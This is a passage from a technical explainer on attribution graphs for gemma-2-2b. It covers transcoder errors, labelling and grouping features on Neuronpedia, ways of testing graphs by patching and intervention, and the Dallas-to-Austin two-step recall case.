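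The largest omission is often in the diagram that accompanies a finding. Researchers usually draw only a few groups of features from a pruned graph, but any scores they report may describe the larger graph. If we drew only E, F1 and L from the toy graph and counted F2 as an error, the drawing would have a replacement score of 0.20 and a completeness score of 0.33, compared with 0.65 and 0.84 for the full graph.

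Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score their simplified diagrams. The diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as those representing that the prompt is a math problem. This is reasonable for showing what is specific to one answer, but a diagram can then look like a full mechanism when the model couldn't produce the answer from the parts shown. One option they suggest is to compare related prompts and set aside the features active on all of them, which would at least give the omissions a clear rule.

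### Attempts to reduce the errors

Larger dictionaries and cross-layer features have helped most so far, but both take a lot of compute. Transcoders are normally trained to copy each MLP's output, and this training doesn't account for which errors affect the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried a more direct approach, further training a set of GPT-2 skip transcoders with all of them in place at once to keep the model's predictions close to the original's.

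The predictions improved, with the KL divergence from the original model's output falling from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, and the researchers didn't take the idea further. They suggest a different balance between the two training goals might work better.

The extra training may have taught the transcoders to compensate for one another's errors. That would improve the final predictions without making any single layer's reconstruction more accurate, so it wouldn't shrink the error nodes, which are calculated layer by layer from the original model's activations. Similarly, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that on Gemma 3 4B, a model reduced to its most active neurons and given a small trained correction matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did,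 even though the neurons had higher reconstruction error. Improving a replacement model's predictions doesn't guarantee smaller error nodes, or vice versa.

Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT with a fixed total of 360 active features per token. It keeps the strongest features across all layers, so difficult layers can have more. Its unexplained variance was 27.07%, compared with 27.64% for a CLT with ten active features in every layer. Reconstruction improved in 27 of the 36 layers but got worse in the last nine. A CLT with JumpReLU, the activation function used in the Gemma Scope transcoders, did worse than both, with 32.17% of the variance unexplained and 452 active features. In that CLT, 41% of the features had stopped activating altogether, compared with about 3% in the other two.

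The new method also had higher replacement and completeness scores than the alternatives. Redistributing features this way, without increasing their total number, might suit gemma-2-2b, whose default transcoders have so few in the middle layers. But the gain over an even distribution was about half a percentage point, and more than a quarter of the variance in Qwen's MLP outputs remained unexplained.

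## Reading and labelling a graph on Neuronpedia

In the data for the Dallas graph, the feature that promotes names of cities is identified only as "21_5943_10", meaning layer 21, feature 5943, token position 10. The algorithm computes the feature's activation and edges, but people or language models have to decide what each feature represents and which features belong together. Neuronpedia is the easiest place to do this for gemma-2-2b.

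### A session with the Dallas prompt

The graph page has one menu for the model and another for the "source set", the site's term for a set of transcoders. The per-layer set for Gemma-2-2B is "GEMMASCOPE-TRANSCODER-16K". A third menu lists finished graphs, including the Dallas graph by Hanna and colleagues. To make a graph, a user clicks "New Graph" and types a prompt. The prompt should stop just before the word of interest, because the graph explains only the next token. Users can also set the pruning thresholds and filter the finished graph further. The shared link to the Dallas graph sets the node threshold to 0.6 instead of the default 0.8.

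A good place to start reading is the "Austin" logit. Clicking any node lists the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to, so the user can work backwards from the answer. If the node is a feature, such as 5943 in layer 21, another pane shows the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes and suppresses most. The user can then label the feature.

Pinning a node copies it to a separate pane, where a small subgraph builds up with weighted edges. There the user can merge features with similar roles into a supernode and name it. The link that Hanna and colleagues give for the Dallas graph has 26 pinned nodes: the "Austin" logit, the tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and 22 feature nodes. They put 19 of the feature nodes into five supernodes:

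| Supernode | Features | Token |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The 22 nodes represent only 21 different features, because feature 15589 of layer 20 appears above both "Dallas" and "is".

The URL stores the pinned nodes, groups and labels, so researchers can share their work by copying the link. They can also extract the feature numbers from the link and use them in an experiment.

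### The website and the library

The circuit-tracer library includes nearly the same viewer as Neuronpedia, with pinning, grouping and top-activating texts. The website adds machine-written feature labels, storage for graphs, and computing power.

The library gives users more control: they can explain a difference between two logits, load their own transcoders, and change features while the model writes a longer text. They can also use models that the website doesn't support. Version 0.3.1 can handle any language model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once the user writes a short mapping of its parts, according to Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Anyone who adds new transcoders also has to supply the top-activating texts, because the viewer can show little about a feature without them.

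Since June 2025, researchers have been able to upload graphs to Neuronpedia that were made with other software or from other models, if the file follows a published format. Early uploads included a GPT-2 graph from Goodfire and one from EleutherAI for a four-layer model.

The website gained most of its other functions over the following year. In August 2025 it added steering, which lets users strengthen or weaken a node or supernode and see how the output changes. Users can also steer with features outside the graph, such as a California feature on the Dallas prompt (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The same update added graphs for Qwen3-4B, at first for prompts of up to 64 tokens, and a wider view for long prompts.

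A November 2025 newsletter from Neuronpedia, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced a "Remix" button for editing a graph's prompt and generating a new graph. For gemma-2-2b, Remix can also switch between the per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, so users can easily check whether a finding depends on that choice. The site also began to display replacement and completeness scores for both the full graph and the user's subgraph, so users can see how much the subgraph leaves out.

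By April 2026, Neuronpedia had added graphs for Gemma 3 and graphs with attention features. Since then, posts on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, have mostly been about other tools, including one that translates a model's internal activity into text. In November 2026, the site's menu still listed April as the date of the last Circuit Tracer update.

Public usage figures cover only the first months. Users generated almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks, or more than 300 a day. Lindsey and colleagues put the total at just over 7,000 by early August 2025, so the rate had fallen to roughly 40 a day. Lin also reported a record 100,000 automated requests in one day in June 2025, but that figure covers the whole site.

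### How features get their labels

Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2. One of its first experiments collected explanations from the public and had language models score them. Language models now write most of the labels. The usual method is to run a large amount of text through the model being studied, collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common.

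What a good label should describe depends on the kind of feature. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* distinguishes three:

- An input feature responds to a particular token or type of token. Its label names what it responds to, such as "Dallas".
- An output feature promotes a particular next token or type of token. Its label starts with "say", as in "say a capital city".
- An abstract feature does neither cleanly. It responds to a context, such as a kind of text or a role in a sentence, and is typical of the middle layers.

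The highlighted words in the top-activating texts often show the difference. A feature that fires on "Texas" probably represents Texas, while one that fires on "in", "from" and "the" just before place names is more likely to be preparing the model to output a place name.

Older labelling methods often missed output features because they looked only at the tokens on which a feature fired. For feature 5943 of layer 21, the older method on Neuronpedia produced a mixture of locations, political words and code. Lin's newer method also gives the language model the tokens that the feature promotes, and it labelled the feature "cities". Promoted tokens aren't always enough to identify a feature. The older method labelled feature 14110 of layer 20 "citation numbers", and the tokens that the feature promotes had nothing to do with numbers. But in every text shown, the token after the strongest activation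 was "8". The newer method checks these following tokens separately and labelled the feature "say 8".

Lin ran the new method on layers 16 to 25, so labels for lower layers still came from other methods at that point. He also warned that very short labels might miss subtle patterns across long passages, though he hadn't found an example of this.

Small differences in a label can change the explanation. Hanna and colleagues put feature 5943 in the group "capital cities / say a capital city", but its machine label is "cities". If the feature promotes all cities equally, it helps explain why the answer is a city, but not why it is a capital. In their graph for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, a group of 13 features labelled "Spanish / non-English text" is similarly ambiguous. A feature for Spanish and a feature for any language other than English would look alike on this prompt, but a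 French prompt could distinguish them.

An accurate label can also be misleading for a particular prompt. One feature active on the Dallas prompt responds to "capital" in the financial sense, as in loans and capital markets. It might be active only because the prompt contains the same word.

### Labels from weights and circuits

Top-activating texts show where a feature fired, but not which earlier words caused it to fire. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to address this with two methods that use the transcoders' weights and connections.

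The first, WeightLens, doesn't need a language model to write the label. It compares a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that match far better than the rest. It also finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens from their labels. It then runs the model being analyzed on each candidate token and drops those that don't activate the feature.

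WeightLens produced validated labels for only 32.7% of the features in the Gemma Scope transcoders. The rest presumably depend on context, so a list of tokens can't describe them. Layer 12, near the middle of the model, was the hardest to label. Neuronpedia's labels were also worse for the features that WeightLens couldn't label, so labels in the middle of a graph deserve extra caution.

The second method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier tokens contributed to a feature through attention heads and hides the other words. It then clusters the examples by the features and heads that contributed to them, and a language model describes each cluster. Feature 619 of layer 12 fires on many kinds of words with no obvious theme, but the contributing tokens suggest that these words refer to something already mentioned, or follow "the", "this", "former" or "latter". Features in layer 7 averaged 4.5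 clusters each, compared with 1.05 in layer 0, so one short label is unlikely to cover everything a layer-7 feature responds to.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with Neuronpedia's labels and another activation-based method on about 250 features per layer. A language model wrote new texts from each label, and the researchers checked whether they activated the feature. WeightLens generally did better on this test, because the activation-based labels were often too broad. The activation-based labels did better on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on text that doesn't fit the label. With every method, changing a single feature rarely moved the output much in the direction the label implied. The researchers think this is because other parts of the model do the same job, and suggest testing groups of features instead.

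### Grouping is a judgement

Supernodes make a graph readable, but no rule determines which features belong together. In the Dallas graph, feature 15589 of layer 20 is in the "Texas" group above "Dallas", but the same feature above "is" has no group. This may be sensible because the feature could play a different role at each position, but another annotator might have grouped both.

The right level of detail also depends on the question. On the Dallas prompt, features for neighbouring Southern states could share one group, while Texas needs its own. On a prompt about American geography in general, they might all share one group. Birardi and Paulo add that some features have several unrelated meanings, and researchers group them only by the meaning that fits the prompt.

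Once the groups exist, linearity gives a simple formula for the edges between them. The direct effect of supernode $S$ on supernode $T$ is the sum of the edges from members of $S$ to members of $T$:

$$A_{S \to T} = \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{t \in T} A_{s \to t}$$

If F1 and F2 in the toy graph from the earlier sections are grouped into a supernode G, the edge from the token E to G is 3, the edge from the error node X to G is 1, and the edge from G to the logit is 6 − 2 = 4. The logit's inputs still add up to 6, with 4 from G and 2 from X. But the drawing no longer shows that F1 suppresses the answer directly. It also no longer shows that F1 activates F2, because that edge is now inside the group.

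The sum also tends to grow with the number of features in each group. Six near-duplicate "Texas" features can produce a thick line even if each has a modest effect. Software can rescale the sums, for example by dividing by the target's total input, so line widths in two diagrams are comparable only if both use the same scaling.

### Grouping by probe prompts

Annotating one graph fully can take a researcher one to two hours, so several groups have tried to automate the work. Birardi and Paulo's method, published in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, labels features by how they respond to a few prompts written for the purpose. It uses gemma-2-2b's large cross-layer transcoder instead of the per-layer ones.

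A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program then records where each feature is most active on each probe and uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word. One that peaks on words like "is" and "the" is a "say" feature, named after a nearby content word. Other features respond to a family of related words, or respond weakly to almost everything. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

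Testing a feature on several probe prompts can help when a single prompt fits more than one label. On the Dallas prompt, one layer-20 feature peaks on "is", so it could be detecting that word. On the probe prompts, it also peaks on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so "say capital" is a better label.

To check the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. They suppressed the groups for one entity, amplified the matching groups for another, and checked whether the model gave the second entity's answer. One control used random features with the same number in each layer. Another used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels. The full dataset has 44,596 runs. Outside the state capitals, the swaps succeeded at these rates:

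| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups contain information about the answer that influence alone doesn't provide. But the rates are for the best combination of groups and strengths found for each pair, so they show what is possible after a search, not what a typical first attempt would achieve. The controls had a similar search over strengths.

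Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic groups with the human-made groups for the Dallas graph. Swaps changed the answer to "Austin" for 38 of 49 other states with the human-made groups and for 40 with the automatic ones, a difference too small to favour either. The human-made groups also covered only the Dallas side of each swap, since nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

### Language models as annotators

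*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) takes a simpler approach on the per-layer graphs. For each feature, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads five top-activating texts and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a description. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

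The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
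| People | 34 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 27 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 208 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test probably favours GPT-5 mini, which formed its groups from written descriptions, because the test measures whether similar descriptions match. People could also use the edges and the features' positions, which the test doesn't measure. In addition, the wrong options come from ungrouped features, and people left most of the features in each graph ungrouped, including some that would have fitted their groups. On the text test, people and GPT-5 mini did about equally well.

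A harder check used the 100 two-step questions about capitals from the pruning test. GPT-5 mini found a group for the state or country in 97 of the 99 graphs that had features for it. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups affected the answer as their labels implied. On arithmetic prompts, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

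The researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, scored how interesting they were, and the researchers reviewed ten and presented two. One prompt ended "the highway begins to follow the North". Gemma continued it with "Fork", and its longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The researchers read this as a sign of planning. But "North Fork" is a common kind of river name, so river features might promote "Fork" without any plan for the words after it. An intervention could help distinguish these explanations.

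### Using graphs without labels

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the structure of the graph, without labelling it, to predict whether code is correct. They had gemma-2-2b-it solve programming problems in Python, Java and C++, and built a graph for each line of code with the Gemma Scope transcoders. They summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the influence of error nodes relative to features, and how densely the nodes connect. They then trained a classifier based on decision trees to tell wrong lines from correct ones.

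The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong line gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Language | CodeCircuit | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| Java | 68.1% | 57.5% |
| C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% |

The baselines estimate errors from the model's confidence or from how its internal representations change. The graphs contain a signal that the baselines miss, but it is too weak for practical use. To catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, the classifier would also flag 78% of the correct ones.

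The signal transfers weakly between programming languages, although He and colleagues describe it as robust across them. Classifiers trained on Java and C++ scored only 55.4% and 53.2% on Python. The classifier trained on Python scored 57.1% on C++, below the best baseline. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on simple properties such as a line's length or position. The number of active features grows with the length of the text, so some of the signal could come from length.

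Another problem is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each line was correct, so the classifier learned to predict GPT-4o's verdicts, not whether the programs pass tests. He and colleagues did check one case by intervention, a binary search in which Gemma had written "high = mid", which can cause an endless loop. When they switched off one middle-layer feature, which they interpret as "greedy matching", the line changed to the correct "high = mid - 1". This shows the feature affected that line, but one repaired bug is little evidence that the graph statistics identify the causes of errors in general.

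## Testing a graph by changing features

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which, as Hanna and Ameisen note, behaves identically to the original model only on the prompt it was built for. But the claim that the "Texas" features led Gemma to "Austin" is about what would have happened if those features had been weaker, and the local model and Gemma can respond differently to any change. The local model keeps its recorded error vectors, whereas each of Gemma's MLPs recomputes its whole output, including the part its transcoder missed. Components that were inactive on the original prompt may also become active and dampen the change.

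Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two models' responses agree. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee close agreement, so researchers treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

### Changing one feature

An intervention in circuit-tracer consists of a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new activation. Hanna and colleagues give the example (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which sets feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5 at position 3, the token "Michael". The library runs the model with this change and returns the new logits and transcoder feature activations. Interventions don't require a graph, so users can also test features they found in other ways. To intervene on Neuronpedia, users pin a node and click "Steer".

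The change applies to the MLP's true output, not to the transcoder's approximation of it. If a per-layer feature has activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, setting its activation to $a'$ turns the MLP output $y$ into

$$y' = y + (a' - a)\,d.$$

Changing a feature from 3 to 0 subtracts $3d$ from the output. Changing it to −6, which is −2 times its original value, subtracts $9d$. Both changes leave the error vector at that layer and position in the output.

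### Three kinds of patching

Replacing a value inside a running model is called patching. The result depends on which later parts of the model can react, and the library offers three options:

| Method | Held fixed | Free to react | Suitable for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-effects patching | All other MLP outputs, attention patterns, normalisation factors | Nothing | A single edge |
| Constrained patching | Attention patterns, and MLP outputs within a chosen range of layers | MLPs after the range | Effects that continue through later features |
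| Iterative patching | Attention patterns | Features within the range, and MLPs after it | The total effect of a change |

In the toy graph from the earlier sections, the choice of patching method and layer range can make feature F1 look like either a cause of the answer or an obstacle to it. The logit is 6. F1 lowers it by 2 directly and raises it by 4.5 through F2. Suppose F1 is in layer 5, F2 is in layer 10 with a threshold of 0.5, and a researcher sets F1 to zero. Direct-effects patching removes only the edge of −2, so the logit rises to 8. With constrained patching in layer 5 alone, F2 can change, and the predicted logit falls to 3.5. If the range runs from layer 5 to layer 10, F2's output can't change, and the predicted logit is 8 again.

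Iterative patching includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks within the range. But it repeatedly encodes and decodes features, so transcoder errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because the change is more precise. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the library's default, so users have to select another method to test a particular edge.

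Constrained patching also avoids counting an effect twice. Suppose a researcher removes all six "Texas" features in the Dallas graph, which range from layer 4 to layer 20. Removing the layer-4 feature may already weaken the ones in later layers, so subtracting those features' full original contributions as well would remove more than was left. Constrained patching instead computes all the altered MLP outputs from the original run and holds them fixed.

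The drawback is having to choose where the range ends. Ameisen and colleagues often tried many end layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Trying them all can be informative. For example, the "Analytics" features in their acronym graph act mainly through features for saying parts of "DAG" in layer 13 and beyond, so a range that covers those layers should block most of the effect. But reporting only the best layer makes a graph's predictions look more successful than they would if the end layer were fixed beforehand.

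### Direct edges pass almost automatically

Some of these tests can hardly fail when attention is frozen. F1 contributes 3 to F2's input through a fixed linear route from F1's decoder vector to F2's encoder vector, and the original model has the same route. Setting F1 to zero must therefore remove those 3 units, apart from any change in normalisation or in the outputs of the MLPs in between. Ameisen and colleagues describe direct interactions as "nearly forced to be confirmed", and as guaranteed when the patching range ends at the target feature's layer.

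Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the answer. Suppressing A will weaken B whether or not the graph is right about the rest, so the informative results are the effects on C and the answer. Whether they also weaken depends on how the model's own MLPs respond to the loss of B, which the transcoders could have approximated incorrectly.

A graph can also be tested by checking whether suppressing some features leaves others largely unchanged, as the graph implies it should. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph for this prompt has two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and one from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group of features had a large effect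 on the answer but a smaller effect on the other group. This fits two parallel paths better than a single chain, in which suppressing the earlier group would also have weakened the later one.

Parallel paths also make negative results hard to interpret. If two mechanisms both support an answer, removing one may change very little, even though the model was using it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore accept that a mechanism can be important without being necessary for the output.

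### Why zero is often not enough

Setting a feature to zero to test it often changes the output very little. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's prediction meaningfully. When they added a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often needed activations well above its usual range. They call their choice of strengths ad hoc, and suspect that the interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely even where the graph describes them correctly.

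A simple calculation shows what incomplete capture would do. Suppose a group of features carries a share $f$ of some signal, and the rest travels through error nodes or through features outside the group. Multiplying the group's activations by $m$ leaves

$$1 - f + mf$$

of the signal. If the group carries 60%, setting it to zero still leaves 40%. Cancelling the signal takes a multiplier of about −0.67. If it took a multiplier of −2, the group would carry only a third of the signal. Real models are not this linear, and researchers usually pick a strength that gives a clear effect, not the smallest one that works. The published strengths therefore can't be converted into shares, but a result that appears only at −5 is weaker evidence that the features account for the mechanism than one that appears at zero.

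The strength needed for a visible effect also depends on the group. In the acronym study, multiplying the "say \_A" group by −1 had only a minor effect on the logit, while multiplying it by −5 had a visible one. The "say \_A" group has one feature, whereas groups such as "say D\_" have six, and it affects the answer mostly through the "say DA" group. So comparing two groups at the same multiplier doesn't show which concept matters more.

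A transcoder feature's activation is never below zero in normal use, so a large negative multiplier puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. Hanna and colleagues, for example, used a multiplier of −4 on Gemma's "Texas" features in a swap with California. The output might then change because the concept is gone, or because the intervention added an unusual vector that later layers handle badly.

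### Turning off Spanish

Hanna and colleagues' paper gives an example using Gemma's per-layer transcoders. The prompt is "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", and Gemma continues it with "baloncesto", or basketball. The graph has separate groups for sports, playing, basketball and "Spanish / non-English text". If Gemma represents the language separately from the sport, suppressing the language group should change the language of the answer but not the sport.

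Hanna and colleagues set each of the group's 13 features to −2 times its original value at every position except the special first token, and kept them there while the model wrote a longer continuation. Decode Research's *Releases*, the library's release notes, show how to do this with one function, which takes an open-ended range of positions so that the change also applies to each new token. The intervention changed Gemma's continuation from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics".

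Gemma stopped writing in Spanish but still wrote about basketball, as the graph suggests it would, so the features clearly affect which language it writes in. The test is broader than the graph, which explains only the token after "al" and has all 13 features at that last position. The intervention also covers the rest of the prompt and every word that follows.

This experiment is a weaker test of the graph's internal steps. Seven of the 13 features are in layers 24 and 25, the last two in the model. No MLP comes after layer 25, so its three features can affect the prediction only directly. If they promote Spanish words, making them negative will demote Spanish words almost by definition. A more demanding test would suppress only the five features in layers 17 to 22, then check whether the later Spanish features weaken and whether the text still turns English.

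Several controls would help to rule out other explanations:

- Gemma's training text was mostly English, so a strong disturbance of any kind might make it fall back on English. Applying changes of the same size to random features in the same layers would show whether this happens.
- Suppressing the same features on the French version, "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au", could help to show whether they are specific to Spanish.
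- Suppressing the basketball group should change the sport and leave the text in Spanish. If it also changed the language, the two pathways would be less separate than they look.
- Hanna and colleagues show one sampled continuation for each condition. Counting how many out of, say, a hundred are in English, at several strengths, would show how reliable the effect is.

### How well graphs predict interventions

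Individual examples can't show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on their 18-layer model, using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In one, they took graphs for 20 prompts and set each feature to zero in turn. They measured how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value, and compared this with the earlier feature's influence on it in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation, was 0.72. In the three scatter plots they published, relatively few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

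A correlation of 0.72 makes influence a fairly good guide to which features to test, but it leaves a lot of room for error on any single pair. The test is also easier to pass than it might seem. Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues used the absolute size of each change, and a feature would count as a success even if it suppressed a feature that the graph shows it promoting. They also kept attention frozen and applied each change from the feature's own layer to two layers above it, a range they call arbitrary. For targets close to the source, much of the agreement therefore comes from direct edges that were bound to be confirmed.

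*DifFRACT* repeats the comparison on FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generating model. Features with more influence in the graph again tended to have larger effects in the original model. But the effects varied at least a thousandfold while influence varied about a hundredfold, and features with the same influence often had very different effects.

#### Comparing the two models' responses

Another test by Ameisen and colleagues compares the local replacement model with the original. They made the same change to both at one token, subtracted the unperturbed activations, and compared the differences layer by layer. They perturbed the activations along a random direction or a feature's encoder vector, or changed an earlier feature. They consider changes to earlier features the most realistic, because random directions may have little to do with what the model normally represents, and encoder vectors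 are the directions the transcoders are most sensitive to.

One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Rescaling the prediction can't reduce this error below $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity, and for 0.8 that minimum is 0.36. So at this layer the local model gets the size of the response about right, and most of the error is in its direction.

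The local model's predictions are reasonably good for a few layers after a change, but the errors grow from layer to layer and the predictions are much worse many layers later. Agreement on direction declines gradually, while the predicted size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the frozen normalisation factors, which can't limit a growing signal as Gemma-style normalisation would.

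This seems to conflict with the many interventions that worked as the graphs suggested. The results may differ partly because the case studies test much coarser predictions. They usually change a whole group of features, check whether other groups and the answer go up or down, and use the layer range with the largest effect. A graph can pass such tests and still be wrong about how much a particular feature in layer 5 affects one in layer 20.

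#### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues ran the same comparison with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), the type used in the standard Gemma graphs. Cosine similarities were roughly the same as for CLTs. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest PLT models, errors built up slightly faster over several layers, perhaps because paths through PLTs are longer.

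The gap is much smaller than the one in replacement scores. PLT graphs explain less of the answer, but the mechanisms they show seem to predict the model's responses about as well. It is uncertain whether this holds for Gemma, because its PLTs have far fewer features than the largest ones for the 18-layer model.

### Evidence from gemma-2-2b

No one seems to have published an equivalent correlation or layer-by-layer comparison for gemma-2-2b. The closest result comes from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, which used constrained patching to test state and country groups. Multiplying a group's activations by zero or by two was enough to lower or raise the probability of the right answer, whether or not Gemma had originally answered the question correctly.

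These multipliers are modest, so the result doesn't depend on pushing the features to negative values. The group is also an intermediate step, and at least part of its effect probably passes through later features. But the experiment tests only whether the answer's probability moves in the expected direction, not whether features with more influence have larger effects. It also covers only one kind of question.

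*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that on the newer Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder reproduces the MLP's response to small input changes mainly through features that each closely match a single neuron. If Gemma 2's transcoders are similar, many of their other features could be active at the right times and still mispredict what happens when an earlier feature changes.

Measuring this would take little new software. The full graph contains the edges needed to calculate influence, and each intervention returns the new feature activations. After pruning at the default settings, the Dallas graph would have roughly 780 nodes, so setting its features to zero one at a time would take fewer than 800 short runs of a small model. Repeating this on a few dozen prompts, with the patching range fixed in advance and the sign of each effect recorded, would produce a stricter version of the 0.72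 figure for gemma-2-2b.

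## Two-step factual recall: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Gemma-2-2b could complete "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two ways. It could recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it could associate Dallas directly with Austin, because the two cities often appear in the same texts and the word "capital" rules out most other places nearby.

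Changing features inside the model can help show whether it reaches Austin through Texas or directly from Dallas. If there is a middle step, replacing the Texas features with those of another state should produce that state's capital. If the model gets Austin directly from Dallas, "Texas" features might still be active because Dallas and Texas often appear together, but changing them should make little difference. A model can also do both at once. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors found a chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut edge from "Dallas" to features for saying "Austin".

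### The groups in Gemma's graph

The annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues link to has these feature nodes, with token positions counted from 0:

| Group | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 4, "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | 7, "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | 9, "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 10, "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| preposition followed by place name | 10, "is" | 18, 19 |
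| no group | 10, "is" | 18, 20, 23 |

The layers fit a two-step process fairly well. "Texas" features are active above "Dallas" from layer 4, while three of the four features for capital cities are in layer 16 or later. The ungrouped layer-20 feature above "is", the last token, where the model produces its answer, is number 15589, which also belongs to the "Texas" group above "Dallas". A layer's MLP processes all positions in parallel, so the feature's activity above "is" can't come from its activity above "Dallas". Attention must have already brought information about Texas or Dallas to the last token.

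The graph has an "Austin" logit but no "Austin" group. If Gemma has a "say Austin" step like Haiku's, the most likely candidate is feature 12237 of layer 23, the last pinned feature before the output. Birardi and Paulo's graph of nearly the same prompt, built with the 2.5-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT), has groups for both "Austin" and "say Austin".

Neither graph rules out a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The hand-made graph has a replacement score of only 0.30, so it leaves most of the influence on the output unexplained. Some of that influence could run from "Dallas" to "Austin" without involving any feature labelled "Texas".

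### Replacing Texas with California

To test the middle step, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. They then ran the Dallas prompt with two changes. At the "Dallas" position, they multiplied the Texas features by −4. They also set the California features to 10 times their original values. Those values presumably came from the Oakland prompt, because a feature that is off on the Dallas prompt would stay at zero under any multiplier. They used constrained patching in layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

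| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | Sacramento | 30.3% |
| not | 7.7% | San | 11.2% |
| the | 5.3% | Austin | 8.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not | 7.7% |
| Fort | 3.6% | the | 4.1% |

Before the swap, "Austin" was at least 12 times as likely as "Sacramento", which wasn't among the top five tokens. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was 3.5 times as likely as "Austin". The probabilities of "not" and "the", which have nothing to do with either state, hardly changed. This suggests the swap altered which capital the model names without doing much general damage.

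The multipliers are large, though. Setting the Texas group to −4 times its normal level would cancel the whole Texas signal even if the group carried only a fifth of that signal. California features at ten times their normal level might also produce "Sacramento" in a model that usually reaches "Austin" by another route. The swap is good evidence that Gemma can use a state represented at this position to choose a capital, but weaker evidence that it normally gets from Dallas to Austin this way, especially because the paper reports only the two changes combined.

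### The per-layer version

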